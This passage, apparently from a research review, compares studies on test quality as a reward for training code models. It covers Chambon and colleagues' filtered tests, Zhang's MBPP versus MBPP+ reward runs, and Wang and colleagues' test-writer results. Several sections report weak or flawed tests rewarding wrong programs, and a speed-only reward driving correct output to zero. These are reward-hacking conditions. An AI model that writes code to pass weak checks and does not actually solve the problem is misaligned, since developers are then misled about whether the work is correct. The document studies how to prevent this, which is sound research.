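Chambon and colleagues therefore filtered the tests before training. They removed tests on which more than 20% of the correct solutions timed out or more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer, with a cap on removals per problem. They then dropped any problem whose remaining tests still rejected more than a quarter of the correct solutions or had a false-accept rate above 5%. This reduced the wider collection from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

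They also compared the original and stricter tests as rewards when training on about 1,000 problems. The table shows pass@1 on their own held-out problems, scored with the stricter tests, and on LiveCodeBench, a separate benchmark.

| Model | Own problems, original reward | Own problems, stricter reward | LiveCodeBench, original reward | LiveCodeBench, stricter reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43.5% | 46.7% | 44.2% | 42.6% |
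| Qwen 2.5 32B | 54.8% | 56.4% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| CWM 32B | 69.8% | 71.5% | 56.4% | 55.3% |

All three models improved on the researchers' own problems. The 7B model's 3.2-point gain is larger than the roughly 2 points that random variation between training runs could produce. All three did slightly worse on LiveCodeBench, but the drops are small compared with the uncertainty of about 4 points from the benchmark's size, so they may be due to chance. They could also mean that the models partly learned to handle the kinds of input the generators produce.

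In the same study, Chambon and colleagues deliberately rewarded some wrong programs. When they rewarded the 7B model only for speed, its share of correct programs fell to zero. When they added a speed bonus that wrong programs could also earn, the share was 39.1%, compared with 46.9% when a program had to be both correct and fast to earn any reward. Both flaws are far cruder than a missing test for an unusual input, and the bonus did much less harm to CWM 32B.

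### MBPP's original tests against the added ones

Zhang came closest to testing EvalPlus directly as a reward. Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 MBPP tasks for 400 steps, basing one copy's reward on MBPP's original tests and the other's on only the tests that MBPP+ adds. Zhang repeated this with five random seeds and used the added tests to score both copies on new tasks.

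Both copies improved by about 2 to 3 percentage points on new MBPP tasks. The copy trained on the added tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. That gap is surprisingly small, especially since the scoring should favour the copy that trained on the same kind of test.

The original tests rewarded many wrong programs, since about 15% of the programs they rewarded failed the added tests. The copy trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training but did no better on new tasks. In 11.9% of the groups where any program passed the original tests, every passing program failed the added tests, so training reinforced only wrong programs in those groups.

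Yet that 15% didn't grow during training. Zhang found that the untrained models already made most of the same mistakes, which suggests that the weak tests mainly failed to correct them. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no growth either, though the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in one of them.

The added tests also have faults, which may help explain the small gap. Zhang checked all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones, and judged 47.57% of them actually wrong. Most of the others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, unstated conventions or resource limits. The share judged wrong was 68.84% under the first version of the checking rules, and it fell as Zhang identified more such cases. So of all the programs that the original tests rewarded, roughly 7% were actually wrong, and the added tests would have denied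 a reward to another 8% that may have deserved one.

A quick check before training can identify the tasks where rewarded programs will most often fail the added tests. Zhang had the untrained model write 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the added ones. This flagged 77 of the 250 training tasks. On those, 45.9% of the programs rewarded during training failed the added tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest. A developer could start with the flagged tasks, checking which of the two suites is at fault before repairing it.

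Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of tests made a fairly small difference. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with fixed tests from several sources and averaged its scores on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench:

| Source of the reward tests | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 51.21 |
| Model without special training in writing tests | 55.40 |
| Humans | 56.23 |
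| Model trained to write tests that expose bugs | 56.75 |

Letting the trained test writer write new tests for each program after seeing it raised the average only to 56.95. In one case, it found a bug in a program that should list, without duplicates, every set of three numbers that add up to zero. The program had passed the human-written tests but failed on `[-2,1,1,1,1]`. EvalPlus's mutator could make that input from `[-2,1,1]` by repeating an item twice.

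No published training run seems to isolate the effect of type-aware mutation. Zhang's added tests mix ChatGPT's seeds with mutated inputs, and the other two studies use tests from language models or generators. A direct experiment would train the same model on the same tasks with three rewards: the original tests, the original tests plus the seeds, and the original tests plus both the seeds and the mutated inputs. It would probably need more than five runs per reward, because Zhang's experiment could not reliably detect differences of about 0.2 to 1.5 points, and mutation's share of the effect may be even smaller.
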